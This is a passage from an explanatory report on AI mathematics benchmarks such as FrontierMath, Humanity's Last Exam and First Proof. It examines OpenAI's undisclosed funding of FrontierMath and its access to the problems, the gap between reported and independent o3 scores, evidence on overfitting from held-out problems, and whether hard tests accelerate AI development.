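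The two sides disagree about whether rising scores reflect anything beyond the exam. If models were only learning to answer HLE questions, they should not have improved much on FrontierMath's unpublished problems over the same period, but they did. AI has since proved famous open problems too, including the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof with Anthropic's Claude. So the general improvement is real, but it is harder to say how much of the rise on HLE itself comes from practice on its public questions. Scores on the private set would help settle this, but Scale AI's preview leaderboard reported none. Practical tests also date quickly, and Artificial Analysis dropped its version of GDPval from its index in the same October update.

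### Tests without an answer key

Epoch AI next used problems that nobody had solved. It released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July. Each problem has a program, called a verifier, that can check a solution even though no one knows one. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

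According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), such a list adds a grading of problems by mathematical significance. It also provides a "denominator", since news of AI solving a famous problem does not show how many similar problems AI has failed to solve. And the list may reveal whether AI can develop new theory rather than apply known techniques, as AI's best results so far had done.

Deciding what counts as a success is harder than on an exam. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. A day earlier it had credited humans with solving another problem, although one of the authors thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI".

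Epoch AI has also removed problems after AI solved them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had failed to solve it with a colleague in 2019 and in several attempts since. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. In July Epoch AI removed the problem from the list because it judged the problem not notable enough. That judgment may be fair, but making it after the solution is known tends to understate what AI has done.

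FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, requires complete proofs. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting ones left. A model has one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

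Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results on 68 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Astra's model family had an almost perfect score on Tier 4, which contains very hard problems with known answers, so a high score on Tier 4 did not carry over to the unsolved problems.

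The contrast is a little exaggerated, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The budget matters too. Astra solved three more of the problems in further attempts, which brought the computing cost of all its attempts, including the benchmark run, to more than $220,000. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI. Public solutions can enter training data, so Epoch AI suggests comparing later models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

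### Written proofs and easy questions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts grade proofs written by AI systems. Each batch has ten problems from current research that the organizers know to be solvable. In June 2026 Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model had got six or seven of the second batch's problems basically right. For the third batch, in October, First Proof (2026) brought 30 reviewers together to grade anonymous solutions for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers lost points, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve.

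The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. It is a harness, software that calls a model many times and checks its work, and it runs on GPT-6 Astra. Astra alone solved seven and cost $36 to run, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil. The reviewers found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average scores for clarity. HLE and FrontierMath do not reveal such faults, because they mark only the final answer. But ten problems are too few for a precise score, and a test that needs 30 experts in a room is hard to repeat for every new model.

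Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction and wrote questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The top five models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But on average they get every prompt in a family right on all four of four tries for only 85.8% of the families.

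That is 16 correct answers in a row. A model that failed at random 3% of the time would do this for only about 61% of the families, so the failures must cluster on particular prompts. Most of them involve images, and 73% of the wrong answers fall under visual perception. For someone who wants to leave a routine task to a model, such consistency may matter more than a score on research mathematics.

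Like HLE, the new test used models to filter questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore show that leading models still get some easy questions wrong, but overstate how often this happens on easy questions in general.

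## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and whether hard tests speed up AI development

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns its original 300 problems and could see many of the answers before it advertised a record score on the benchmark. The public learned of the company's role only on the day it announced that score, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Later results on problems that OpenAI had not seen gave no sign of cheating. The affair also drew attention to the broader criticism that hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), help AI companies build more capable models sooner. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

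### How the funding became public

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 without naming OpenAI, which had funded it. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from disclosing the funding publicly without permission. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, Epoch asked for permission before the launch but received it only in the lead-up to OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded an earlier pilot.

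OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December and reported that it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored at most 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not mention in the note that OpenAI could see the problems.

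In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that the contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role. In a reply quoted by Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. He cited two safeguards: a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material, and a held-out set that the company had not seen.

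Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing the held-out set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until they had tested o3 on it. Epoch AI also described the set as unfinished in a clarification published later that month.

### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI had commissioned the 300 base problems and owned all of them. Fifty were intended for the held-out set, and OpenAI would receive only the questions for those, not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

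The Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that such a set was not really held out, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to solve them too.

His objection applies to Tiers 1–3 but not to Tier 4. In 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

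Testing itself can expose questions, however. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website, so the questions passed through OpenAI's servers. It tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security", according to its notes on the benchmark.

The page for the corrected benchmark now carries a notice that OpenAI funded it and has "exclusive access to a subset", with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. "Subset" is accurate but suggests a smaller share than OpenAI had in the original version, which was 94% of the private questions and 78% of their solutions.

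### What the contributors knew

In his apology, Besiroglu blamed the contract for Epoch AI's silence. Epoch AI later acknowledged in a clarification that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told only some of them, without naming the company. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI withheld OpenAI's name, but not why many contributors heard nothing about a sponsor.

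This mattered to people who might have refused to help an AI company, because they could not take the sponsor into account unless they guessed who it was. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who contributed, guessed from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. He thought it offered a worse balance between safety and AI capabilities than his other research, and he drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it. He later thought he had been right to stay, because he had learned from working on something with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous".

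Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

### Checking the o3 score

Another complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could check the o3 result. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This is believable because the 180-problem version that OpenAI used for its early tests is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the o3 announcement. However, the company may have received some problems earlier.

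Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, just after the model's release. The score was about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's figure. Romer had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

The two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing on each problem. The released model used less. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, in line with Epoch AI's.

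OpenAI's use of a smaller set of problems can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score amounted to about 45 of 180 problems. If all 180 were among the 290 that Epoch AI used, and the released model had solved only those same 45, it would still have scored about 16%.

A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32%, obtained with a Python tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own. Models can answer multiple-choice questions without running programs, so the testing software probably matters less on GPQA. The FrontierMath gaps may therefore reflect better software and more computing, but tuning the software on problems OpenAI owned would produce much the same gaps.

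Epoch AI's April test could not rule this out, because it used problems that OpenAI could see.

### Results on the held-out problems

Tier 4 allows a better check, because OpenAI had neither the questions nor the answers for 20 of the problems. A model that had learned the other 28 should do better on them than on these 20. OpenAI's models did better on the 20, as the table shows. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count problems it solved in at least one of two runs.

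| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. That is fair, but the comparison can't exclude a small advantage from access to the problems that weren't held out. If the held-out problems and the rest were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. So the held-out problems were probably easier for AI models, or had fewer errors in their answer key, and this could hide some benefit from access. A rival model's scores on the same two groups would help, but Epoch AI's reports on these records give the split only for OpenAI's models.

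On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. The smaller group had only 53 problems, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Later scores are more convincing. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. The correction removed seven private problems, so if the held-out set has not otherwise changed, at least 13 of its 20 problems remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. The correction also provides indirect evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized the original answer key would have lost points for its wrong answers when Epoch AI fixed the key. Instead, the reported Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doubled.

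The complaint that access was unequal stands despite these results. OpenAI can run most of the problems whenever it likes, including on unfinished models, while its competitors depend on Epoch AI to test theirs. Still, the advantage can't have been decisive, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026 without OpenAI's level of access.

### Other commercial ties

Epoch AI gets most of its money from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since 2022 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, nearly half of it awarded in October 2026. But Epoch AI has worked for or with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

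Its work with OpenAI in 2026 included a "FrontierMath Data Audit", presumably connected with the review that led to the corrected version. OpenAI seems to have had a part in a correction that greatly raised its own models' scores. The owner of a faulty test has good reason to fix it, and correcting wrong answers should help every capable model, so this is not suspicious in itself.

Some evidence also suggests that a company can't simply buy a good score. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch AI published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Epoch AI had signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept full editorial control.

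Critics also point to the later careers of Epoch AI's staff. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments and tests for AI companies and aims to automate all work. Mechanize is a separate company, and its founding is weak evidence about how Epoch AI built FrontierMath, but it shows that the skills needed to measure AI are also useful for improving it.

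HLE has commercial ties of its own. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, and a test that exposes gaps in models' expert knowledge is good publicity for expert-written data. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was an adviser to both Scale AI and xAI when the exam came out, for a symbolic one-dollar salary from each. The small salary limits his financial interest but doesn't make him independent of the companies.

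### Do hard tests speed up AI development?

A project causes capabilities acceleration when it makes AI systems more capable sooner than they would otherwise have been. Critics of hard tests argue that developers need a new target once their models have mastered the old tests, and that they then optimize for the new test or use it to check and advertise their models. Critics also claim that the resulting progress would not have come as soon without the test, and that the harm outweighs the value of measuring AI. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

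Hard tests do give AI developers a target. Machine learning researchers try many changes and keep those that work, so they need a test that can measure improvement. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but argued that being able to test models on them at will would make this trial and error easier.

Such a test is most useful to developers when models' scores are neither very low nor very high. On 300 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a developer comparing two versions of a model could usually recognize a gain of about seven points. A model that scores 98% has no room for such a gain. At 2%, a real improvement may add only a few correct answers, which could be luck. FrontierMath would therefore have been a poor guide for developers when it came out, and a much better one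 in 2025 and early 2026.

A company can benefit from FrontierMath without training on its few hundred problems, which are very little training data anyway. The LessWrong post gives the example of a process reward model, a second AI model that scores each step of a solution and helps the main model choose between lines of reasoning. Developers could use FrontierMath to check whether those scores lead to correct answers. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Another commenter replied that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for such checks, but the original poster doubted that these would work as well.

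There is no public evidence that OpenAI used FrontierMath this way. McAleese's denial covers o1 and o3 but not later models, for which the company had much more time. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

There is much better evidence that FrontierMath is used in advertising. OpenAI featured it in its launches of both o3 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI changed some of the comparison scores after first publishing the Astra announcement. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed at 97.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1's went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, or 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points. Forlini notes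 that leading such rankings can help a company win customers and sometimes hire researchers. A test could speed up development indirectly in this way, even if nobody used it to improve a model.

Showing that progress would have been slower without the test is much harder. Epoch AI advertised a minimum fee of $300 per question. At that rate, 300 problems would cost $90,000, plus salaries and reviewing. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion estimated that OpenAI spent around $400,000 on a single attempt at the ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI could easily have paid for its own problems, and the commenter doubted that hiring mathematicians would have taken it much longer.

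This assumes that the mathematicians would have been equally willing to work for OpenAI. Some might have refused, or asked for more money than they would from a nonprofit. If so, the secrecy about the funding could have helped OpenAI get better problems, or get them sooner. But Anthropic's progress suggests that access to the problems was not essential. A public contest for the highest score might still have pushed every company to work harder on mathematics, but we can't check this against a world without FrontierMath. The best evidence that the test sped up development is that OpenAI valued it enough to fund it, keep exclusive access and order a harder set. This is evidence that the test was useful, but it doesn't show how much time the test saved, if any.

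The benchmark builders defend their work mainly by arguing that society needs to know what AI can do. Phan and colleagues present HLE as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. Our World in Data republishes FrontierMath scores for the general public, with a note about OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organization itself is "decidedly neutral". It accepts that many of its projects may advance AI, but says it chooses them mainly to improve public understanding.

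That defense is more awkward for the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce AI's risks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and his colleague Mantas Mazeika urged safety researchers to avoid work that also improves general capabilities. HLE measures general capabilities, and every developer can use its public questions as a target. Publishing the questions avoids the unfairness of FrontierMath's arrangement but makes acceleration more likely.

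The public would still get most of the benefit if an independent group kept the questions private and tested only newly released models. The commenter who worried about OpenAI's access did not object to this kind of test. But testing is expensive. The $400,000 that OpenAI reportedly spent on ARC-AGI would pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI, so a nonprofit that ran every test itself might have to use cheaper settings and underestimate what the models can do. Epoch AI found a different funder, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, for the pilot of its later set of unsolved problems, but it still worked with OpenAI on a program to check the solutions.
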